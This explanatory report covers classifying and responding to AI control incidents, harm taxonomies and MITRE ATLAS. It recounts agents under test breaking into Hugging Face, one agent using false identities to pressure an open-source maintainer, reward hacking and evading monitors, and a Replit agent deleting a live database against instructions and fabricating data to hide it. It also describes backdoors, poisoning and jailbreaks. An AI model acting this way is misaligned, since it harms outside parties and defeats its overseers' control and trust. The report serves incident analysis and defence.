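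The advice on recovery has no real equivalent in conventional security. If an incident happens during training, the developer should not repair the model in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect. Training changes a model according to what earns a reward, so if a developer penalises an agent only when a monitor catches it, the agent may learn to avoid the monitor and continue the behaviour.

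### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents running on a combination of OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to confine them, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that investigators believe the agents chose the company because it might hold solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. Hugging Face found no unauthorised release and no effect on the material it publishes.

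The magazine describes this as reward hacking, which means achieving the measured result in a way the test's designers did not intend. It says unintended hacking is more likely when a task is very hard or impossible, when only the final answer counts, when the agents have many tools, and when harm to outsiders doesn't lower the score. It also cites research by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found in 2025 that telling a model not to reward-hack had a negligible effect. A written rule may therefore do little to enforce the limit it states.

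The breach fits the definition of a control incident well. The agents left an environment meant to contain them and attacked a real company, though no one had instructed them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Because the definition covers "one or more" agents, this can still be a single control incident. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Infosecurity Magazine gives a different explanation, but the motive doesn't affect the classification, which depends on what the agents did and whether anyone had directed them.

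It is harder to say whether the breach was also an AI incident under the OECD's definition. It was if the intrusion itself counts as harm to property, but someone who requires a loss beyond the cost of investigation and cleanup would record it as a hazard.

The second case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In late July it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation of hacking ability. It had run the same challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who refused. According to ITWeb, AISI contained the incident within about an hour and notified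 those affected.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some of the providers' safeguards, so 10 in 122 isn't a failure rate for products on sale. The agents exceeded their task, which was an exercise and did not include deceiving real people. Connecting to the internet was not a breach, because they had permission to use it. The case became a control incident as soon as an agent acted against the project, even though the attempt failed. If AISI's own systems had blocked the first message to the maintainer, that sequence would have been a control near-miss.

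AISI's investigators found no harm, so this was a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The person who stopped the malicious code worked for neither AISI nor a model's developer, so the absence of harm is not good evidence that the safeguards worked. By 1 October, according to Eurasia Review, AISI had described additional network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test designs.

The third case has the least public evidence. TechRadar lists the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, among the outside systems that AI agents reached during training or evaluations. It reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the portal, was not training or evaluating an agent at the time. If nobody directed the agent to enter the portal, this was a control incident, because a test does not normally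 include a real government service. The article gives no details of any harm to patients. Until someone determines whether the agent saw or changed anyone's records, the sensible OECD label is "hazard", with a note that it may become an incident.

The definition fits a set of incidents at Anthropic less well. TechRadar reports that the company mainly blamed failures in its test software and operations. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left its test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. If a model's task was to attack a simulated company and it attacked a real one by mistake, it arguably did what its operator had instructed.

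However, the agencies list exploiting weaknesses caused by human error as one example of a control incident, so a mistake in the set-up doesn't automatically exclude a case. The classification depends heavily on the exact instructions. A model that had good reason to think its target was simulated is closer to the agent that misread an honest complaint than to the agent that approved its own refund.

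### When nobody knows whether there was an instruction

Responders usually have to act before they know whether someone instructed the agent. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss both prompt injections and unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Backdoors are even harder to rule out. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that a Microsoft researcher planted one that stays dormant until its trigger appears and could be extremely difficult to find. Investigators can seldom prove that an action was "uninstructed", because they would have to show that nobody gave an instruction.

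An organisation can stop the agent, revoke its credentials and preserve the evidence before it knows whether an attacker was involved. The agencies advise keeping the model's weights, the environment it ran in, and logs that include the actions the system rejected, so that investigators can look for hidden instructions or a backdoor later. In the meantime, the organisation can record a suspected control incident and change the label if it finds an attacker.

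Eurasia Review similarly recommends that incident records separate what an agent did from what researchers think it intended, and rely on tool logs, network records and accounts from the people affected.

This reply is convincing for a laboratory that runs its own model. A company that rents an agent from a vendor may not have the weights or the full logs, so it depends on the vendor to say whether the agent received a hidden instruction. The vendor has an interest in the answer, since an attack may look less embarrassing than an agent that exceeded its task unprompted. A vendor that blames a prompt injection should be able to produce the injected text.

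### What the practices offer outside victims

CISA says the guidance is aimed at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, and the agencies add that it may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Hugging Face and Services Australia were doing neither when the agents reached them. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says that about half reached an outside party. It objects that a document written for laboratories leaves these victims exposed. For instance, the agencies tell the laboratory to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control", so the victim has to find and cancel any access the agent gained to the victim's own systems.

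Under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. In May, CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released separate guidance for organisations that use agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the guidance covers five groups of risks, including agents' behaviour and accountability for it. A victim that uses no AI can follow SP 800-61r3 as it would for any other intrusion.

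But the objection is strong when it comes to notification, because a victim can only respond to an intrusion it knows about. The October practices are voluntary, so a laboratory faces no penalty under them for notifying a victim late. TechRadar points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. An agency with that policy, notified after 84 days, would have had six days to save its earliest records of the breach. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but that duty wouldn't necessarily help a foreign health service.

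### One event in two records

OpenAI and Hugging Face can both be right to classify the July breach differently. OpenAI had a control incident because its own agents caused the problem and nobody had attacked it, while Hugging Face was the target of unauthorised access, which is an ordinary intrusion. The same difference appears in the other cases.

| Case | Record of the organisation running the agent | Record of the outside party |
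|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Control incident | Intrusion |
| AISI tests | Control incident | Attempted attack that a maintainer stopped |
| Medicare portal | Control incident, if nobody instructed the agent | Intrusion |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Disputed, because the models may have followed their instructions | Intrusion, where a model gained access |

An outside victim can classify the incident without knowing why the agent acted, so it can begin its response and report to CISA or the police before the developer finishes investigating. The developer and the victim may also need different parts of NIST's revised guide, as MeriTalk outlines it. The possible Part B on unintended actions would suit OpenAI, while Hugging Face would need the advice on cybersecurity incidents.

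Calling the breach only a cyberattack would lose information, though one label might be simpler and less confusing than two. Hugging Face's logs show what the agents did inside its systems, and the agents could not have written those logs without tampering with them. OpenAI has the agents' instructions and the record of their reasoning. Neither company can explain the whole event from its own evidence.

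After meeting any legal duties, developers are encouraged to share information on control incidents and near misses with specialised AI centres at NIST and the NSA, while a victim would normally report an intrusion to CISA. The two reports need to refer to each other, or anyone who adds them up will count the same breach twice.

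## Taxonomies of harm and cause

Once an organisation has decided that an event was a control incident or an intrusion, it knows who should handle it. To compare the event with others, it also has to describe who was harmed and what failed. It can do this with a taxonomy, which is a set of categories with rules for applying them. The main taxonomies for AI incidents come from a research centre at Georgetown University, editors of the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two Indian government researchers. They differ in how much they record about harm, cause and severity, and none has categories for attackers' techniques, which MITRE ATLAS covers.

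### Categories of harm

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed its harm framework while annotating about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity, a harm or potential harm to it, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link is direct if the harm would have been avoided without the AI system or if the system had behaved differently.

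When a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, it was an AI harm because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. An AI-powered driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, but that was not an AI harm because the cause was staff failing to deploy the train's brakes after a maintenance check.

CSET then divides harm into two types, each with suggested categories and an "other" box:

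- Tangible harm is material, so a third party can verify it. It covers physical health and safety, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment.
- Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly. It covers detrimental content such as hate speech, bias and differential treatment, and violations of privacy, human or civil rights, or democratic norms.

Coders also record whether the harm occurred (a "harm event") or only could have (a "harm issue"). CSET's version for the AI Incident Database adds near misses as a separate level. A self-driving car running a red light at an empty crossing is a harm issue, but it is a near miss if a pedestrian has to jump clear.

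The database version is narrower than the general framework. Its coders don't separate actual from potential harm when the harm is intangible, because press reports rarely contain enough detail to tell them apart. It also singles out only three kinds of intangible harm and leaves privacy and psychological harm to possible future editions. If the furniture retailer's chatbot shows one customer another's address, a coder has no obvious category for it.

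CSET's taxonomy classifies most kinds of harm in detail. It also records context such as the sector and how closely people supervised the system, but it doesn't identify the technical cause, and CSET left severity for future work. According to CSET, its staff coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

### Categories of cause

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) focuses on the technology. For each incident, a coder records what the system was for, which AI methods it used and which technical failures led to the harm. Coders working from newspaper articles can usually identify the goal but often have to guess at the failure. To make such guesses visible, Paeth and colleagues explain, coders mark each entry as "known" or "potential", copy the passage they relied on and write down their reasoning. A later editor with better evidence can then upgrade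 or downgrade the entry.

Suppose the retailer's agent refunds a sofa that nobody bought. If outsiders know only about the payment, "the model followed an instruction hidden in a letter" is a potential cause. It becomes a known cause once the retailer publishes the letter with its hidden text.

GMF has no fields for the harm to the victim or its severity, and it covers only technical failures. When a fraudster makes a convincing deepfake, there is no technical failure to record because the software did what its user wanted. Incidents that last for years are also hard to classify, because the operator may have replaced the model several times.

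The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks drawn from many sources, has a much coarser causal taxonomy. The AI Incident Database lists its three attributes:

- entity: human, AI or other
- intent: intentional, unintentional or other
- timing: before deployment, after deployment or other.

Classifying incidents by actor, intent and timing is quick and separates malicious use from malfunction, but it doesn't show what failed. A biased hiring tool and a self-driving car that hits a cyclist could both be classified as "AI, unintentional, after deployment", although they need very different repairs.

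MIT also sorts risks by domain. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses an export of MIT's incident tracker, lists seven: malicious actors; AI system safety, failures and limitations; discrimination and toxicity; misinformation; privacy and security; human-computer interaction; and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The list mixes responsible parties ("malicious actors"), results ("misinformation") and causes ("failures and limitations"). The domain counts in the export add up to the total number of incidents, so each incident apparently has one domain. If a fraudster spreads false news with a deepfake, the coder has to choose between at least two domains.

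### Forms that cover the whole incident

The OECD's common reporting framework is broader, with 29 criteria under eight dimensions. The OECD collected 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of them and added 19 to fill gaps.

| Dimension | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, date, country, name of the system |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type and quantity of harm |
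| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, effects on human rights |
| Economic context | 4 | Industry, critical infrastructure |
| Data and input | 1 | Link to training data |
| AI model | 3 | Link to the model, interaction between systems |
| Task and output | 2 | Task, level of autonomy |
| Other information | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

Only seven criteria are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI relates to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type. The reporter chooses the harm type from physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, and human or fundamental rights.

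The OECD framework deals with cause mainly by asking how the AI was related to the incident. It offers six answers, and a reporter can select several. The AI can be the direct cause, a contributing factor, or a system that failed to act, such as a fraud detector that missed suspicious transactions. The indirect links are overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Reporters can use optional boxes to record a link to the training data or the model, but the framework has no detailed list of technical faults like the one GMF is meant to provide.

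The date and the name of the system are optional. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and someone refused a loan by an algorithm may not know which company built it. But a report with only the mandatory fields might not show when the harm happened, who was harmed or which product was involved. An editor would struggle to tell whether two such reports described the same event.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, also try to cover harm, cause and severity together. They found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents, had basic fields for severity, cause or the version of the application. (CSET's and GMF's annotations are an additional layer that covers only some of the AI Incident Database's records.) Their general schema has 30 fields, including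 eight for different kinds of harm. A separate taxonomy for sectors such as telecoms and energy classifies each incident under five headings:

- type: network disruption, degraded service, security breach, AI mismanagement, operational failure or predictive maintenance failure
- affected system: core network, edge or access network, data transmission, cloud, connected devices or physical infrastructure
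- severity: critical, high, moderate or low
- cause: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability or human-related AI error
- harm: physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal or regulatory, or human rights.

The heading for the affected system would be useful to a network operator, and the general schemes have no equivalent. The cause categories are weaker because they can repeat the incident type. If an AI misses the signs that a transformer is about to fail, a coder can record the type as a predictive maintenance failure and the cause as a predictive maintenance error, which doesn't explain why the AI missed them. There is also no clear category for a correctly configured model that gives a wrong answer.

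### The Replit deletion in each scheme

A Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, though he later recovered the data. The categories leave a lot of room for judgement in classifying this incident, so the table gives one defensible coding under each scheme.

| Scheme | Possible coding | Where coders could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm event, financial loss | Data is neither money nor a physical object, so "other" may fit better. Some might choose "near miss" because the data came back |
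| GMF | Goal: writing software. Method: language model with tools. Known failure: the agent could alter live data. Potential failure: the model lost track of its instructions | Whether the agent's own explanation is evidence of the cause |
| OECD | Direct cause, economic or property harm, severity "incident" | "Human error" also fits, because people gave the agent access to live data |
| MIT | AI, unintentional, after deployment; domain of system failures and limitations | The agent ran the deletion against an explicit instruction, which some coders might call intentional |
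| Agarwal and Nene | AI mismanagement, cloud infrastructure, low severity, AI misconfiguration, economic harm | The case may be out of scope, and the cause could be a human-related error |

The disagreement about harm depends partly on when each coder classified the case. The agent had replied that a rollback wouldn't work, so an early coder could reasonably have recorded a permanent loss. A record needs the date of the coding as well as the date of the incident, so that readers know which facts the coder had.

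The disagreement about cause matters more for prevention. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. A coder using GMF can record the lack of separation alongside the model's behaviour, but a coder using MIT's causal taxonomy has to choose an entity, and choosing "AI" draws attention away from the missing separation, which Replit's engineers could fix most reliably.

The agent also fabricated data to cover up its error, and none of the schemes has an obvious category for this. A CSET coder might record it as detrimental content, which also covers hate speech and misinformation, but that label would poorly describe an agent misleading its own user.

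### How far coders agree

Hoffmann and Frase found that CSET's annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera failed to broadcast a match because it kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might argue that it distressed the referee or the fans. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced such variation but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

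Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders each mark 90 of 100 incidents as harmful and give the same label to 86 of them. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

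The agreement corrected for chance is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Coders seem to agree less about causes than about harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, and two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150. The study describes their chance-corrected agreement as acceptable on harm categories but only moderate on failure modes and on the flags for worst-case incidents. This fits the evidence coders have, since a news story normally describes the victim but may not mention the software's design.

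Coders can also agree because they share an assumption. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), when reports didn't establish whether harm had occurred, the two researchers coding the incidents imagined the worst case and coded that. When a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong and the user had suffered significant harm. This rule makes the coding more consistent, but the dataset would mislead anyone who reads it as a record of realized harm.

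*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) classifies what people did to repair the harm rather than the harm itself, but it has some of the clearest reliability figures. Three coders labelled 200 incidents from AIAAIC, with a reliability of 93% for the reparative actions and 90% for the people or organisations involved. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, matched the human labels in 87% of cases for actions and 79% for people or organisations. The researchers then used it to code the rest of the 1,060 incidents. The labelled sample had 20 incidents for each type of action, so rare actions made up a larger share of it than of the full database, and the model's accuracy on the full database could differ.

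*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to assign 6,639 incidents to 20 categories. Of these, 6,297 came from security databases, where entries read like engineering notes, and 342 came from AIAAIC, where they read like journalism. The study treats its counts for the AIAAIC incidents as less reliable. A model that classifies software flaws well may not do as well with news about discrimination.

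*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares agreement within every pair of human raters to agreement within every human-model pair, on the topics of autonomous vehicle injuries and chatbots. Agreement between humans gives a realistic upper limit for the model's agreement with them. One pair had a perfect kappa of 1.0, but the researchers did not rely on it because the labels might have leaked to the rater. They tested one model, once per topic, so they couldn't tell whether it would give the same answers again.

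MIT's tracker depends on machine coding more than any of the other schemes do. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original tool as a proof of concept that applied MIT's taxonomies to the whole AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page claims that the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article. However, the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* states that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. This may be out of date, because the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of eight models against labels that human raters had agreed on.

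Both undated pages advise users to treat patterns in the data as indicative. This is sensible because even a model that matched the experts perfectly would, like them, depend on the reports being accurate. If the first news story about the Replit deletion wrongly described the data as lost, the model and the experts would probably make the same mistake.

### Severity

EchoLeak, the vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, scored 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. A single score works fairly well for a software flaw because it combines properties engineers can check, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the victim has to click something, and what the attacker could then read or change. These properties stay the same until someone changes the software, and the score helps security teams decide what to patch first.

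The severity of a loss depends on who bears it. A loss of 300 euros hardly matters to a furniture chain but could leave a customer unable to pay the rent. There is also no common unit for measuring the harm of a broken arm, a wrongful arrest and a leaked medical record. Harm can continue long after the incident. A Dutch algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is difficult to say when such harm began or ended, so an early severity score could be far too low.

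Most of the proposed alternatives use labels, such as the OECD's hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. These labels combine how bad something is with whether it happened, so it isn't clear whether a serious hazard should rank above or below a minor incident. A flaw that could have killed a hundred people probably deserves more attention than a mistaken refund, but it comes earlier in the list.

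Agarwal and Nene's four levels depend mainly on the extent of the disruption, with examples ranging from brief slowdowns at the lowest level to nationwide outages at the highest. This helps a network operator decide how many engineers to send, but it is a weaker measure of harm to victims, because a brief local fault can be fatal if it cuts off an emergency call.

The MIT tracker has separate ratings for 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten derive from CSET's taxonomy, and the project added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Separate ratings are an improvement because nobody has to weigh reputational damage against physical injury. But "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so it can mean that the harm was tiny, that there was none or that the journalist didn't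 mention it. The scale also doesn't capture harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

Turning such labels into numbers can lead people to do arithmetic that the labels don't justify. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses an export with ratings from 0 to 5, and warns that the ratings are ordered but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. One incident rated 1 and another rated 5 have the same average as two rated 3, but if 5 means mass deaths, the two pairs are hardly equivalent.

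Some measures of agreement have the same problem of treating levels as evenly spaced. The MIT project's tests use quadratic weighted kappa, which is a reasonable way to catch gross errors because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In its standard form, a disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

Numbers are more useful when they measure a system's behaviour in repeated tests. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) illustrate their auditing firm's method with published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed private email addresses in 0% of trials when given no example of such a leak, 51% when given one and 84% when given three. The firm converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 and reports the highest, because an average would hide how easily the protection fails.

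The thresholds are still a judgement, and Eticas calls them a first attempt. It gives its top severity to a leak rate of 60% if the user supplied the data during the conversation, but to a rate of 30% if the model memorised the data in training, in which case people may not realise that it is at risk. The thresholds also rate how badly a system might behave, so a system can be rated poorly for an 84% leak rate on test data even though the leaks hurt no one.

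Before choosing a severity label, it is better to quantify the harm to people. The OECD's framework already has an optional criterion for deaths, injuries, financial losses and the number of people affected. With those figures, a hospital regulator and a bank can each apply their own threshold for "serious" to the same incident, and revise their classification when new victims come forward.

### One common scheme or several

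Advocates of a common scheme argue that records are hard to combine without one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies. Hoffmann and Frase found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both showed a steep rise in incidents but had substantially different totals, probably because they defined and collected harms differently. Mylius told TIME that the AI Incident Database's lack of a comprehensive structure makes trends very difficult to see. The OECD considers the matter urgent mainly because agreeing on fields early takes less work than converting thousands of old records.

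But people using the same form can still disagree about what belongs in it. Agarwal and Nene argue that a copyright lawsuit over the training of AI models may not fit the OECD's definition of an incident. That definition explicitly includes breaches of intellectual property rights, so another coder could count the same case as an incident if a breach had occurred.

Purpose-built schemes can also include fields that would be a burden elsewhere. A telecoms operator needs to know which part of its network failed, and an engineer needs the kind of analysis that GMF provides. If every reporter had to fill in all of these fields, many would guess or give up. When a scheme doesn't suit an incident, leaving its fields blank is better than forcing an answer, because recording an invented technical failure for a deepfake would corrupt the data that engineers rely on.

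A practical objection to having many schemes is that detailed coding takes a lot of work. The OECD counts 70 criteria in CSET's taxonomy and 18 in GMF, and each had been applied to less than a third of the AI Incident Database when Paeth and colleagues reviewed it. Language models reduce the work of applying another scheme to old records, but this weakens the objection only where someone has checked the results against those of human coders.

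The best compromise is a small common core with optional extensions. The OECD proposes something close to this, and *When it comes to AI incidents* suggests the same arrangement for security. The core should favour facts that different coders can verify, including the date and the product when the reporter knows them. It can also include provisional judgements of harm type and severity, provided that the record keeps the original evidence. A regulator who later adopts a different scale can then recode the Replit deletion from that evidence rather than from an earlier coder's label.

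## What the MITRE ATLAS catalogue contains

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) names and numbers the methods used to attack AI systems, so that two companies can tell whether they faced the same attack. A security team needs to know the method to look for it elsewhere, and a record of only the harm and the cause leaves it out. MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and a machine-readable data file. Release 2026.07 of the file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), lists 16 aims an attacker might have and well over a hundred ways of achieving them.

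### How the records fit together

ATLAS has five kinds of record, and the identifier shows which kind a record is.

- A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack. AML.TA0010, Exfiltration, is the aim of getting data out.
- A technique is a way of achieving a tactic. AML.T0051 is LLM Prompt Injection, where "LLM" stands for large language model.
- A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. AML.T0051.001, Indirect, covers instructions that a model picks up from a document, database or website instead of from the person typing.
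- A mitigation is a defence. AML.M0010, Input Restoration, means processing a model's inputs before the model sees them, according to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS records.
- A case study tells the story of one attack in steps. AML.CS0009 describes the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

Case studies are either incidents or exercises. PromptRiskDB labels Tay an "incident" and a 2024 study of poisoning web-scale datasets an "exercise". Anyone who counts all case studies as attacks will therefore include demonstrations by researchers.

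Techniques connect the other records. If the furniture retailer's staff find hidden text in a complaint letter, they can look up AML.T0051.001 and go from there to defences and earlier cases. Technique pages on the website have shown examples from case study steps since October 2021, according to MITRE's release notes (2021).

One technique can serve several tactics. For example, an attacker might jailbreak a language model (get it to ignore its safety rules) to obtain text it should withhold, which MITRE treats as Defense Evasion. If the attacker jailbreaks the model to make it use tools on their behalf, the tactic is Privilege Escalation. An incident record should note both the technique and the tactic, because the technique alone doesn't show what the attacker wanted.

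### The 16 tactics

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It adapted fourteen of the tactics from ATT&CK and added AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which are specific to AI. The table lists the tactics in roughly the order of an attack, though an attacker may skip or repeat some.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | ATT&CK counterpart |
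|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the victim's AI systems and research | TA0043 |
| Resource Development | Build, buy or steal what the attack needs, such as accounts or computing power | TA0042 |
| Initial Access | Get a first foothold in the system | TA0001 |
| **AI Model Access** | Reach the model itself, directly or through a product that uses it | None, specific to AI |
| Execution | Run malicious code hidden in AI files or software | TA0002 |
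| Persistence | Keep the foothold after restarts or changed passwords | TA0003 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | TA0004 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by security software that uses AI | TA0005 |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | TA0006 |
| Discovery | Find out what is inside the victim's AI environment | TA0007 |
| Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems, such as model stores or agents | TA0008 |
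| Collection | Gather models, data and other useful material | TA0009 |
| **AI Attack Staging** | Prepare and tailor the attack on the model | None, specific to AI |
| Command and Control | Communicate with systems the attacker has compromised | TA0011 |
| Exfiltration | Get stolen material out | TA0010 |
| Impact | Disrupt, manipulate or destroy AI systems and data, or erode confidence in them | TA0040 |

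AI Model Access ranges from full knowledge of the model's inner workings to the ability to affect only what its sensors pick up. Anyone who could walk past the British traffic camera that misread a shirt had the second kind of access.

In AI Attack Staging, an attacker might train a substitute for the victim's model and test attacks on it. An input that fools the substitute often fools the original too. The victim can't see this because it happens on the attacker's machines, and MITRE warns that such offline techniques are difficult to mitigate.

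MITRE also describes most of the other 14 tactics in terms of AI, although its descriptions of Privilege Escalation and Credential Access don't mention it. Persistence in ATLAS, for example, often means leaving behind poisoned training data or an altered model, whereas an intruder in an ordinary network might create a hidden account, which the security team can find and delete. Changing every password would not fix the retailer's chatbot if it had learned from the attacker's examples.

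### Using ATLAS together with ATT&CK

A security team may need both ATLAS and ATT&CK for one incident. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, copies a model and sends it to an outside server, much of the attack is ordinary computer crime. ATLAS covers the last step with a single broad technique, Exfiltration via Cyber Means, and refers readers to ATT&CK for the details.

Of the 143 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0090, 27 have a field that names a related ATT&CK technique. The match is sometimes loose. For example, ATLAS links both Serverless (renting cloud functions to hide an attack's origin) and AI Service Proxies (accessing AI models through resellers) to the same ATT&CK sub-technique.

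The two catalogues also change at different times. In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explains. Release 2026.07 of ATLAS kept the old name. A team that merges records from both has to decide which of the new tactics each ATLAS Defense Evasion entry belongs to. Stealth is usually the closer match, since the ATLAS tactic is about avoiding detection.

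The division of subjects between ATT&CK and ATLAS is also becoming less clear. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added techniques that focus on AI or use it, and a campaign involving an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. ATLAS includes phishing and deepfakes, which criminals can use against people who have no AI system. An organisation that searches only ATLAS for attacks involving AI will miss some.

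### From the Threat Matrix to monthly releases

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, which MITRE began in 2020. An early version of MITRE's *Case Studies Page* for the matrix lists 11 cases, including Tay, and argues that attacks on machine learning were no longer confined to academic settings. But several of the cases were demonstrations, such as MITRE's own physical attack on face identification.

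The ATLAS website opened in June 2021, according to MITRE (2021). MITRE's release notes give these totals for three versions of the data:

| Version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 2.2.0 | October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |

According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 also had 26 mitigations. Release 2026.07 is larger. It has 77 techniques and 66 sub-techniques up to AML.T0090, and the numbering continues to at least AML.T0115. The highest number doesn't give the total number of techniques, because 14 of the numbers up to 90 are unused.

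The number of tactics fell to 15 and then returned to 16. MITRE apparently removed some of the tactics it had imported from ATT&CK and restored them when it had AI-related techniques to put under them. The data file dates Privilege Escalation and Credential Access to October 2023, Command and Control to April 2024, and Lateral Movement to October 2025.

Totals on other websites can be compared with MITRE's only if the reader knows what each one counts. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security company's guide, gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 of November 2025. MITRE's notes for version 5.0.0, two months earlier, give 66 techniques, or 112 including sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes monthly, so a total soon becomes useless without a version number, which in newer releases shows the year and month.

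Growth in the catalogue doesn't show that attacks became more common. In 2021, MITRE added Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill for AI services. In March 2026 it added three sub-techniques for different ways of doing this, but the evidence label on all three indicates research rather than use by criminals.

### One entry, field by field

AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning, is one of the oldest entries and a fairly typical one.

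| Field | Content | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| ID | AML.T0020 | Citing the technique in a report |
| UUID | A long string of letters and digits | Letting software identify the record |
| Object type | Technique | Separating techniques from tactics and other records |
| Name | Training Data Poisoning | Helping people recognise it |
| Description | How attackers tamper with training data, and the possible effects | Deciding whether an event fits |
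| Platforms | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI | Finding techniques relevant to a system |
| Maturity | Realized | Showing how strong the evidence is |
| Created | 13 May 2021 | Tracing the entry's history |
| Modified | 31 July 2026 | Noticing that something has changed |
| References | None | Citing outside sources |

The description matters most to someone classifying an incident. It covers adding, removing or changing training examples, changing their labels, and manipulating the processes that collect data or feedback. The effects range from a general loss of performance to a backdoor. According to the description, the behaviour may persist after the poisoned data is gone, so deleting the bad examples may not repair the model.

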